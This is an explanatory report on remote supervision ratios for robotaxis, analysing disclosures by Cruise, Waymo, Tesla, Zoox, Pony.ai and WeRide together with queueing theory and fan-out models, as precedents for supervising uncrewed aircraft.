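# Remote supervision ratios in robotaxis, mining, rail and air traffic control as precedents for uncrewed aviation

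## What is a supervision ratio, and why does aviation look to other industries for one?

A supervision ratio, usually written 1:N, is the number of vehicles (N) in operation for each person on duty to oversee or help them. Driverless taxis, unmanned mine trucks and some metro lines already run with one person, or a small team, looking after many vehicles, and an air traffic controller handles many flights at once. Companies that build uncrewed aircraft (cargo planes, delivery drones and air taxis with no pilot on board) want to work the same way but have very little experience of it.

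Operators want one pilot to supervise several aircraft mainly to save labour. A remote pilot is still responsible for the flight, so an operator that needs one for every aircraft in the air saves little. It does save some labour, because a remote pilot who lands one plane can take over another in a different city, while an onboard pilot would have to wait at an outstation for the return load. The large savings come later, when automation lets each pilot supervise several aircraft. In *Automated Air Cargo Operations Market Research and Forecast*, a study for NASA, Andrews, Lara and colleagues (2021) put the average number of pilots for a small regional freighter at 1.5, falling to 0.5 and then to 0.2 as automation increases. Their baseline forecast has one-to-many supervision covering 75 percent of the regional cargo fleet after 20 years, though it rests on approval dates they call speculative.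 They found no business case for remotely piloting long-haul freighters, because pilots make up a small share of the cost. NASA also cites the pilot shortage as a reason to have one person manage several cargo aircraft.

US law gives operators few chances to practise supervising several drones at once. The rule for small drones bars anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one aircraft at a time (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, reports that this still applied in November 2026 to anyone without a waiver. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), listed package delivery, crop monitoring and wildfire response among the uses that would benefit from a change. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a broader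 rule for flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Under the draft, the FAA would judge requests to fly several drones case by case, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA admits in its *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) that it needs data from real operations to write sensible rules, while operators need the rules before they can run those operations.

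Experiments fill some of the gap, but their results look very inconsistent. In field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised 100 assorted robots, though *GURU* also notes that the person's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. After tests at NASA's Langley centre, researchers concluded that more than four aircraft would be a problem, Brinkmann reported in the magazine Aerospace America. NASA's Politowicz told Brinkmann that the ratio depends on what the operator has to do, and that the Langley result may not apply to every kind of drone. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, which NASA hired to work on the question, likewise said in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios* that the ratio depends on other factors, and that no systematic method exists for setting it.

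Industries that already use one-to-many supervision every day can supply some of the experience that aviation lacks. Copying their ratios is risky, though, because two companies can mean quite different things by the same ratio.

### One workforce, six ratios

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up the number of people employed with the number on duty at one time. In early 2026 seven self-driving companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff, and their shift patterns show how large the difference is. Aurora runs driverless trucks around the clock. Its assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. That averages 42 of the 168 hours in a week, so keeping one position staffed at all times takes four people, before allowing for illness and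 holidays. Breaks reduce the number at work further. May Mobility's letter describes a shift from 9:45 to 18:00 with 80 minutes of breaks, so on average about a sixth of the people on shift are away from their desks.

A hypothetical company has a fleet of 600 vehicles. At the evening peak, 480 are in operation and the rest are charging or in the workshop. The company employs 96 remote assistants. Of these, 24 are on shift, with 20 at their desks and 4 on a break. Another 36 people on the same shift do other support work, such as roadside recovery, customer calls and fleet planning.

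| Vehicles and people in the count | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, assistants on the payroll | 600 ÷ 96 | about 1:6 |
| Vehicles in operation, all support staff on shift | 480 ÷ 60 | 1:8 |
| Vehicles in operation, assistants on shift | 480 ÷ 24 | 1:20 |
| Vehicles in operation, assistants at their desks | 480 ÷ 20 | 1:24 |
| Whole fleet, assistants on shift | 600 ÷ 24 | 1:25 |
| Whole fleet, assistants at their desks | 600 ÷ 20 | 1:30 |

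Every row describes the same situation on the road. The third row, 1:20, fits the definition of a supervision ratio for this team of assistants, but that figure applies only to the evening peak. At four in the morning, with 120 vehicles out and the same 24 people on shift, the ratio is 1:5.

Real figures have to be broken down in the same way. Waymo's letter to the senator gives about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, which is the count in the fifth row. The letter lists mechanics, depot staff and others who keep the cars running as separate groups. The 0.5 pilots per freighter in the study by Andrews and colleagues could mean one-to-many supervision, with one pilot responsible for two aircraft in the air. It could equally mean that one pilot flies a single aircraft while a second is loaded on the ground, which is not one-to-many supervision.

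The ratio also doesn't show how vehicles are assigned. A ratio of 1:20 can mean that each person watches a fixed list of 20 vehicles, or it can be the average for a pool of assistants who each handle at most one vehicle at a time. Aviation researchers write m:N for a team of m people who share N aircraft, but even that notation has lost favour. NASA's m:N Working Group now calls itself the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations group (DRONELIFE, 2026). According to Commercial UAV News, the group's researchers found that traffic density, the area under watch and the person's role all affect how many aircraft one person can manage.

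### Four jobs under one name

The person's role matters most, because at least four different jobs go by the name "one-to-many".

In continuous monitoring, a person watches a set of vehicles, ready to step in. Automation controls each vehicle until the person intervenes and takes over. The burden is noticing when to intervene, since a vehicle in trouble may not alert them. The UK standards body BSI (2023) counts this as remote driving if the person must be ready for an immediate, safety-critical intervention, even if they never touch a control.

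Answering requests from cars is a different job from monitoring them. Waymo told the senator that its assistants do not watch any car or group of cars. The car's software sends a question, an assistant replies, typically within seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool to help the next car. The software controls the vehicle the whole time and can reject the answer. Waymo added that most questions resolve themselves before anyone replies. Tesla's letter describes staff who monitor a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will.

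An air traffic controller tells aircraft where to go and keeps them apart, while the pilot, or an autopilot the pilot monitors, controls each aircraft from second to second. Lacher argued in an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology that a controller with 15 or more flights is managing one block of airspace with many moving parts, not 15 separate aircraft. A remote pilot whose aircraft are in several blocks has to listen for controllers' instructions on several radio frequencies and judge whether each aircraft can safely follow its instruction before sending the command.

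Planning and dispatching covers choosing routes, checking weather and loads, and changing the plan when something breaks, while the crew or the onboard software controls the vehicle. The word "dispatcher" refers to different jobs in aviation and trucking. When Senator Markey compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, Waymo rejected the comparison, saying that an aircraft dispatcher actively follows a flight for its whole duration. Aurora, answering Markey in the same month, compared its assistants to trucking dispatchers, who give a human driver information and advice.

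Plans for uncrewed aircraft tend to mix these jobs. The FAA describes the pilot of a crewed aircraft as looking out for other traffic, talking to controllers and monitoring the instruments. Its proposed drone rule makes an operations supervisor responsible for the safety of the whole operation and adds flight coordinators, who are more directly involved in each flight, where the aircraft's design calls for them. Andrews and colleagues use "remote supervision" for a flight that does not need constant attention because the aircraft can handle unknown situations by itself. A company that promises 1:10 might mean any of these arrangements, and a person who could comfortably handle ten aircraft under one of them might fail with three under another.

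### Assistance, driving and the safe fallback state

For road vehicles, the most important distinction is between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or approval while the vehicle controls its own movement. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, defines it as guidance without direct control. BSI's definition also excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly. Many people call this "teleoperation", but FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently.

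Motional's letter describes an ordinary example of remote assistance. A robotaxi reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends its remote centre a picture of the scene and a plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then makes the manoeuvre itself, but only if its sensors show that the way is clear.

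When a Tesla robotaxi is stuck in an awkward spot and everything else has failed, a remote operator may take direct control, provided the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and drive it out of the way at up to 10 mph. This avoids waiting for someone to come out and move it. While the operator is driving, the ratio is 1:1, whatever the company's average, because nobody can steer two cars at once.

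It is not always clear who counts as a remote driver. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, yet it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep out of a fast lane at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Under BSI's wording, anyone who steers or accelerates a car from a distance is a remote driver, and a strict reader might well include an agent using this tool.

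Assistance is workable at high ratios because a vehicle that cannot go on puts itself into a safe fallback state. This state is known in road rules as a "minimal risk condition", and in practice it usually means that the vehicle is stationary and out of the traffic. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car whose problem nobody can solve remotely stays where it is until field staff arrive. A late answer causes delay and may annoy the drivers behind, but the design does not depend on a quick human reply to prevent a crash. A plane in cruise, by contrast, cannot pull over or stop in the air.

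### What to ask of a precedent

A ratio from another industry is worth something to aviation only with its working conditions attached. Four questions bring most of them out.

1. What does the person do? A ratio for answering requests says little about how many vehicles a person can watch continuously, and a controller's count of flights says little about how many aircraft one pilot can command.

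2. How often does a vehicle need help, and for how long? Twenty vehicles that each need ten seconds a day are a light load, while two that each need forty minutes of every hour are already too many for one person. The answer also changes with the software. Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen as its system has improved, so its assistants could cover more cars without getting any better at the job.

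3. What does the vehicle do while it waits? If it can stop safely and stay stopped, a slow answer is mostly an inconvenience. If it has to keep moving, it is using up fuel or battery and the person has a deadline.

4. What happens when many vehicles need help together? An average conceals this completely. In the invented fleet above, 20 assistants at their desks are plenty on a normal evening. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 200 cars send requests in the same minute, 20 get an answer and 180 wait. Zoox's letter describes one precaution: the company tracks how busy its assistants are in real time, and it will bring in more of them, shift work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking a robotaxi out of service is easy enough when it is parked at the kerb. An operator whose aircraft are already in the air has to keep looking after every one of them until it lands.

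## How many robotaxis does one remote assistant cover?

Robotaxi companies have published figures ranging from 10 to about 40 cars per remote assistant. The figures differ partly because the companies count different things. Few of them also publish how often a car needs help, and without that number an outsider can't tell whether an assistant with 40 cars is idle or overwhelmed.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

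Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), disclosed more than its American rivals have since, though under pressure. On 2 October 2023 a collision in San Francisco injured a pedestrian. Cruise grounded its driverless cars, and the New York Times then reported that staff had been stepping in every few miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the forum Hacker News, and a spokesperson gave the broadcaster CNBC more detail.

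According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. A car opened an assistance session every four to five miles and spent 2 to 4 percent of its time on the road in one. Cruise also told CNBC that it answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

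The three-second figure is how long it took an assistant to answer, and doesn't include the session itself. Vogt wrote that many sessions took only seconds because the assistant just had to confirm a plan, while others took longer because the assistant had to guide the car through a tricky situation. He added that the software often opened a session before it was certain to need help, and that many cars resolved the problem before anyone looked. People therefore made decisions less often than once every four to five miles, but Vogt didn't say how much less often.

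The New York Times had also reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle for its 400 cars, in a passage that the forum user intercst quoted to fellow investors in *Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*. That is more than 20 times the staffing implied by Cruise's ratio, but the two figures cover different groups of workers. Vogt believed that the newspaper's number included everyone who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars as well as the remote assistants.

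The arithmetic supports his account. If the newspaper's figure applied to all 400 cars, the fleet had about 600 workers. At one assistant per 15 to 20 cars, it needed 20 to 27 assistants on duty at a time, or roughly 80 to 110 on the payroll if it takes four people to staff each position around the clock. That leaves around 500 workers doing other jobs.

Vogt also wrote that Cruise was deliberately overstaffed. In a small fleet, a few cars in trouble in the same neighbourhood can overwhelm a small team, so the company kept spare assistants for such bursts. Cruise's own percentages only partly support this. Fifteen cars that need help 2 percent of the time occupy one assistant for 30 percent of a shift, leaving a generous margin, but 20 cars at 4 percent take up 80 percent of it. Vogt expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car for bursts. The San Francisco blackout later tested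 that expectation on Waymo's cars.

Cruise never got to test it. California's regulators had already taken away its permits to run driverless cars, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It planned to merge Cruise's technical teams with its own to work on driver assistance and self-driving for private cars (GM, 2024). The ratio of 1:15 to 1:20 therefore comes from a few hundred cars running 2023 software, with staffing that their owner considered generous.

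### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo's figures are more recent and describe a much larger fleet. *Advice, not control* (2026), which Waymo published the day it answered Senator Markey, reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That works out to about 43 cars per assistant.

Dividing Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars by its roughly 70 remote assistants gives about 43 cars each, but this isn't a supervision ratio because the 3,000 includes cars that aren't in operation. The 70 also work in several job grades and can't all do each other's work. Waymo keeps its own ratio confidential, along with its operating manuals, so nobody outside can check 43 against it. The company also plans its staffing by city and time of day, so "about 70" must cover busier and quieter hours.

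Waymo's reported mileage allows a rough estimate of how many of its cars are driving at any moment. The fleet covers four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour, averaged over day and night. If a robotaxi in city traffic averages 15 mph, including stops, about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. The ratio would be 28 at an average speed of 12 mph and 17 at 20 mph.

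The speeds are assumptions. The estimate also leaves out cars that are in service but waiting at the kerb for a passenger, so the true ratio is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the estimate is close to Cruise's 15 to 20. Much of the apparent progress from Cruise's ratio to Waymo's 43 may come from counting parked cars.

By 1 September 2026 the fleet had grown to at least 3,800 cars, the total of Bloomberg's city-by-city counts relayed in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Dividing that by the 70 assistants on duty in February gives 54 cars per assistant, but the number on duty could have risen or fallen since then. Waymo told Markey that it expects requests per mile to keep falling and will adjust its staffing to match.

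### One request from start to finish

According to Waymo's letter, a request for remote assistance starts when the car's software encounters an ambiguous scene, such as an obstacle in its lane. The software may send a request even if it could confidently continue alone, because Waymo regards a second opinion as an extra layer of safety. This practice increases the number of requests without making the cars more dependent on people.

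Waymo's system then looks for an available assistant who has passed the test for that kind of request. All the assistants belong to a common pool, but each task has its own test, and an assistant's account opens only the tools for the tasks they have passed. The tasks range in difficulty from checking whether a cabin is empty or needs cleaning to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the situation before the answer arrives. If advice arrives in time to be useful, the software checks it against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it.

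Waymo has published a video in which a remote assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the assistant suggested merging back into the road, and the car did so. This one incident took two pieces of advice, so the number of requests can differ from the number of problems.

Afterwards the assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may well come from a car in another city. Waymo logs every exchange and scores assistants on accuracy and speed.

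A separate Waymo group, the Event Response Team, handles crashes. Its members are the company's most senior assistants, all working in the United States. They deal with the police and the passenger, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. This work can occupy an assistant for far longer than a question about an obstacle.

The team is part of the 70 assistants on duty. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. If the people on duty split the same way, at most 35 team members are available at once, or one for every 86 cars in the fleet. The number is probably lower, because the American half also includes ordinary assistants. Waymo doesn't publish the team's ratio, which matters more after a serious crash than the overall figure of 43 cars per assistant.

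### How much the delay matters

Placing assistants abroad lengthens the trip that a request makes over the network. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on the seven companies' letters and their answers to follow-up questions. It gives these one-way delays in milliseconds (ms):

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | not given |
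| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's staff find the spread alarming. They cite research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. The comparison with remote driving is weak for most of these companies. A Waymo exchange takes seconds, and at the usual speeds the network accounts for about half a second at most. Most of the remaining time goes to the person reading the scene, and the car does its own braking throughout.

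A delayed picture could still mislead an assistant about a fast-changing scene. That risk grows with the delay and is greatest when the assistant is driving the car remotely. Of the seven companies, only Tesla has assistants who can take over the driving, and it gave Markey no latency figure.

Waymo requires its remote assistants to escalate if the connection delay becomes significant, and a car that can't hold a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over. The company also runs four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, and moves work to the others if one goes down.

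### Tesla, Zoox and May Mobility

Tesla's assistants have an unusually wide set of controls. Besides giving advice, they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, change its destination and reboot its systems. If all of this fails, they can drive the car at up to 10 mph. It is slightly unclear when they may take over, because Tesla's letter gives the condition as 2 mph or less in one answer and a standstill in another.

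Tesla would presumably need more people per car if this happened often. The company calls it rare but gives no numbers. When Markey asked how many assistants work at each of its centres, Tesla named the cities, Austin and Palo Alto, but did not give the headcount.

Zoox takes robotaxis out of service when its remote assistants have too much to do, so the number of robotaxis per assistant varies with how much help the vehicles need. As an invented example, one assistant might cover 10 robotaxis on a day with roadworks all over the city and 40 on a quiet Sunday. A single published ratio would hide this adjustment, which keeps the assistants' workload tolerable.

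Zoox told Markey that TeleGuidance, its name for remote assistance, monitors the robotaxis in its fleet, although its staff only become involved in a car's decisions after the car sends a request. Waymo avoids the word "monitor", and its assistants don't watch the cars between requests. Zoox doesn't explain how much watching its monitoring involves. If someone at Zoox does watch the whole fleet, its staffing can't be compared directly with Waymo's.

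May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. Before each shift, they fill in a questionnaire about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager checks that they are fit to work. Tesla allows two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch for seven and a half hours at the desk.

Waymo lets tired assistants log out when they need to, and the system passes their requests to someone else. This is easy only because no assistant is responsible for particular cars, so each can leave between requests. A person watching a fixed group of vehicles has to hand over the whole group first. A remote pilot with several aircraft in the air would be in the same position, so an operator would need a relief pilot who already knew the state of each flight.

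### Ratios from China

Chinese robotaxi companies quote ratios more freely, mainly to investors, who read them as a sign of falling costs. In Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief executive James Peng was confident of reaching 1:30 by the end of that year, which he explained as one remote assistant being able to monitor 30 vehicles. This was a forecast, and "monitor" only loosely describes what the company's staff seem to do.

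Tiancheng Lou, Pony AI's chief technology officer, told investors in the company's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that remote assistants give only high-level guidance and that the software on board is responsible for avoiding collisions. By then the fleet had passed 1,700 cars. At one assistant per 30 cars, covering 1,700 cars at once would take 57 assistants.

WeRide (2026) reported that its ratio of remote assistants to cars had improved from 1:10 in 2024 to 1:40. It credited an upgraded assistance system and software that handles rare situations better, and listed the higher number of cars per assistant among the reasons why the total cost of owning and running a car had fallen by 38 percent. Most of the gain presumably came from cars that need less help and tools that make helping quicker, rather than from more capable assistants. WeRide doesn't say which cars or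 people it includes in the ratio.

WeRide's later accounts make its 1:40 ratio harder to interpret. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 1,800 robotaxis and lists 79 employees under "operations". At 1:40, 1,800 cars would need 45 assistants on duty at a time, or about 180 on the payroll for round-the-clock service. WeRide may list its assistants under another heading, or they may work for partners or contractors, since the company relies on partners for much of its business abroad. The ratio may also apply only to China, where WeRide reported it, or the fleet may never all be on the road at once.

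An outside estimate looks much lower than either company's figure. Wong reports in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* that Goldman Sachs puts the current ratio at six vehicles for each member of remote operations staff and expects 26 by 2035. It is unclear from the article whether the bank is counting everyone employed or only people on duty. If it is counting everyone employed, and each position takes four people to staff, six vehicles per employee is 24 per person on duty, which is between Cruise's ratio and Pony.ai's target. If it is counting only people on duty, the bank and the companies disagree substantially.

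Wong also interviewed assistants at Pony.ai, where better driving software hasn't shrunk the job as fast as one might expect because the assistants have turned to helping passengers. The company's cars used to stop behind a vehicle parked at the roadside and wait for guidance, but now they usually drive around it. The assistants now return lost earphones, calm first-time riders and remind people to fasten their seat belts.

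During a hailstorm over Beijing in September 2025, the cars pulled over by themselves. One assistant then spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and phoning the people still inside. An assistant supervising air taxis would have to do both tasks, but one supervising uncrewed cargo planes would have nobody on board to phone.

Training also adds to the payroll. After a month of instruction, a new assistant at Pony.ai typically spends about six months supervised one-to-one by an experienced colleague. A company that is doubling its fleet may therefore have two people doing one person's work at many of its desks, and so cover fewer robotaxis per assistant than it will once the trainees can work alone.

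### The number that nobody would give

None of the seven American companies would tell Markey how often its assistants help its cars. Markey's office takes the refusals as a sign that the companies are hiding how autonomous the cars are. Waymo said that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its software resolves most of them on its own, and that the details would help competitors. May Mobility argued that the numbers could be misleading because companies define these measures differently.

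May Mobility is right that companies' figures are hard to compare. In 2023, Cruise said its cars had a remote assistance session every four to five miles, while the New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles in the same fleet. Cruise's figure included both questions that a person answered and questions that the car had already resolved. Withholding both the numbers and their definitions does not help, and companies could instead publish them together.

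According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. This partial disclosure is good evidence that the cars learned to drive around such obstacles, but it doesn't show that they request help less often overall, since the share would also fall if other kinds of request had multiplied.

Waymo's four million miles a week, spread over 70 assistants, is about 340 miles of driving per assistant per hour. If the cars opened a session as often as Cruise's did, each assistant would receive 68 to 85 sessions an hour. If they needed help once every 50 miles, each would receive about seven. The ratio is 43 cars per assistant in both cases, so it doesn't show how busy the assistants are.

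### The school bus

High ratios also depend on vehicles staying safe when assistants make mistakes. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, promised that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Lou made a broader claim, telling investors that Pony.ai's design ensures a remote assistant cannot cause an accident through a wrong input or a network delay.

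A Waymo incident is a counterexample to these promises. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, which is illegal. Markey's office cites the finding, dated 3 March 2026, as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

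The doubt is justified, but the failure was in checking an answer about what a scene means, which is much harder for the software than checking a suggested path. A car can check a path against its own sensors and reject one that would take it into a cyclist, as the car in Waymo's video did. If it requests help because it can't determine whether it must wait for a bus, it has little to test a wrong answer against. An empty road doesn't prove that going ahead is safe, because traffic has to stop for a school bus in case a child runs out from somewhere a driver or sensor can't see.

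So the companies' safeguard is probably strong against a badly drawn path but weak against a misread situation. Waymo's design makes that weakness worse in one respect, because people answer only the requests that its software hasn't already resolved.

Markey's staff wonder whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The question about licences is reasonable, because Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold local licences and receive training in American road rules. The report contains no evidence for either explanation.

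One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Markey asked each company for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none, and Waymo withheld its answer as confidential. Waymo suspends assistants from live work as soon as they make a mistake, until they have had more training. But it also measures them on speed, and an assistant who has to answer 80 requests an hour has less time for each, and so less time to notice a stop sign, than one who answers seven.

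## How does the need for help determine how many vehicles one person can cover?

An assistant who gets 80 requests an hour is busy for about 13 minutes of that hour if each takes ten seconds, but can't keep up if each takes a minute. Staffing therefore depends on the offered load, which is the average number of people that a fleet's requests keep busy:

a = N × λ × s

The offered load is N × λ × s, where N is the number of vehicles in operation, λ is the number of requests each vehicle sends per hour, and s is the time it takes to handle one request, in hours. Lecture notes (2011) from the Technion, an Israeli university, describe this load as the minutes of work that arrive per minute. If 20 vehicles each send two requests an hour, and each request takes a minute and a half (0.025 hours), the offered load is 20 × 2 × 0.025 = 1, exactly enough work for one person who never pauses.

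One person would still fall behind. If the requests would keep a people busy on average and c people share the work, each is busy for a fraction a/c of the time, and the queue grows without limit once a reaches c. Because requests come at irregular intervals, even an overworked assistant is sometimes idle and can't use that time to handle later requests.

Waits rise steeply as operators get close to being busy all the time. In an example from the Technion, 100 call-centre agents spend three and three-quarter minutes on each call. At 1,400 calls an hour, they are busy 87.5 percent of the time and callers wait two seconds on average. At 1,550 calls an hour, the average wait is 48 seconds. An increase of about 2 percent, to 1,585 calls, raises it to more than three and a half minutes.

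Cruise's assistants spent 30 to 80 percent of a shift helping cars, an offered load of 0.3 to 0.8 per assistant. At a load of 0.8, an assistant responsible for a fixed list of 20 cars would already have been helping one of them when four in five requests arrived. The average wait would have been four times the handling time, or around three minutes if the cars averaged 15 mph.

Cruise reported answering more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds, which is only possible if assistants share the requests. If 20 assistants covered 400 cars and each assistant was still busy 80 percent of the time, only about a quarter of requests would have to wait, typically for about ten seconds, according to the standard queueing formula. But roughly a fifth of all requests would take longer than three seconds to answer, so Cruise's assistants were probably busy for well under 80 percent of the time.

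This formula can give almost any ratio, depending on how much help the vehicles need. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Beyond safety drivers* that a tenth of American cars were driverless, each needed help once every 11,000 miles, and each problem took ten minutes. They calculated that 103 remote staff could cover the New York area at peak times, and that one remote worker could replace 14,840 drivers. The 14,840 figure isn't a supervision ratio, because most of those drivers' cars are parked at any given moment. It also depends heavily on the assumption of 11,000 miles between problems, which was the best result in California's 2018 test reports. In 2023, Cruise's cars opened remote help sessions more than 2,000 times as often as that, although many of those sessions needed no human decision.

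Remote driving is at the other extreme, because the handling time is the whole drive. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that a fleet of remotely driven trucks needed about 0.6 operators per truck, or fewer than two trucks per person, to nearly eliminate delays. One operator can cover more than one truck by switching to another between trips.

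### Why a large team covers more vehicles per person

Sharing requests among more people lets each of them cover more vehicles. A rule of thumb that the Danish telephone engineer Agner Erlang introduced in 1913 shows how many people a shared pool needs:

c ≈ a + β√a

The first term covers the average amount of work, and the second adds spare people for busy moments. If requests arrive independently, the number of vehicles needing help at once varies around a with a standard deviation of √a. The operator chooses β, the number of standard deviations of spare capacity to provide. With β = 2, about 3 percent of requests in a large pool have to wait, according to a formula in notes from the Technion. A fleet with four times the load needs twice as many spare people, because the second term grows with the square root of the load.

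The table applies the rule to invented fleets whose vehicles each need help 2 percent of the time, with β = 2.

| Vehicles in operation | Offered load | People on duty | Ratio | Time each person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 1:17 | 33% |
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 1:25 | 50% |
| 800 | 16 | 24 | 1:33 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 76 | 1:39 | 79% |
| 12,000 | 240 | 271 | 1:44 | 89% |

As a fleet grows from 50 to 3,000 vehicles, the ratio of vehicles to people more than doubles, even though the vehicles are no better, because the people are idle for less of their shift. When a company's ratio improves as it expands, part of the gain may come from this effect.

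These figures are only an illustration. The row for 3,000 vehicles happens to resemble Waymo's fleet, but Waymo's rate of requests isn't public.

Small operators do slightly worse than the table suggests. With three people for 50 vehicles, about 9 percent of requests have to wait, according to the exact formula. A fourth person cuts that to 2 percent but lowers the ratio to about 1:12. *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* found that approximations of this kind either give the best staffing level or miss it by one agent, which is a large error in a team of three.

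Growth alone can't push the ratio in this example past 1:50, because a vehicle that needs help 2 percent of the time takes up a fiftieth of one person's time. If better software cut that need to 1 percent, 41 people could cover the fleet of 3,000, a ratio of 1:73. Halving the time spent handling each request would have the same effect on staffing.

However, reducing the number of requests and shortening them affect waiting times differently. In the fleet of 3,000 with 76 people, requests that have to wait do so for an average of one-sixteenth of the handling time, or two and a half seconds if each request takes 40 seconds to handle. If vehicles instead have rare problems that take 40 minutes each, the offered load and the ratio can be the same, but the average wait for delayed requests is two and a half minutes. This matters most for a vehicle that can't stop.

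People also do the job worse when they have too little idle time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping to that limit would take 86 people for the fleet of 3,000, a ratio of 1:35, and a larger fleet would not improve the ratio any further.

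The 70 percent limit may not apply to answering short requests. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum describe large call centres that keep agents busy 90 to 95 percent of the time while answering about half of callers immediately, though they call such centres exceptional. But a robotaxi company has good reason to keep its staff less busy, because a hurried answer about a school bus is much more dangerous than one about a phone bill.

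### Fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, defines a robot's neglect time as how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The number of robots one person can operate, called the fan-out, is the neglect time divided by the time the person spends on each intervention, plus one. A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10.

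Fan-out is the number of vehicles at which one person's offered load reaches 1. Cruise's cars spent 2 to 4 percent of their time in assistance, which gives a fan-out of 25 to 50, well above the 15 to 20 cars each assistant covered. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance to study how a robot's autonomy and its interface together determine whether a person has time for other robots.

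Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. An operator can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down, which also slows the work. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person gains nothing.

An operator can't plan on reaching the fan-out, because each robot would have to need attention just as the person finished with the previous one, and the person would have to notice at once and never rest. Switching between robots also takes time, because the person has to choose a robot, find out what has happened to it and work out what it should do next before giving any instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining this context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

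They also expect each intervention to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more of them to choose between and remember. If s rises with N in the formula for offered load, doubling the number of vehicles more than doubles the work.

Cummings and Mitchell added the vehicle's waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

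If the robot in the example above waits two minutes for help each time, its fan-out drops from 10 to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell classify the second kind of delay as a loss of situation awareness, because the person no longer has an accurate picture of what the vehicles are doing.

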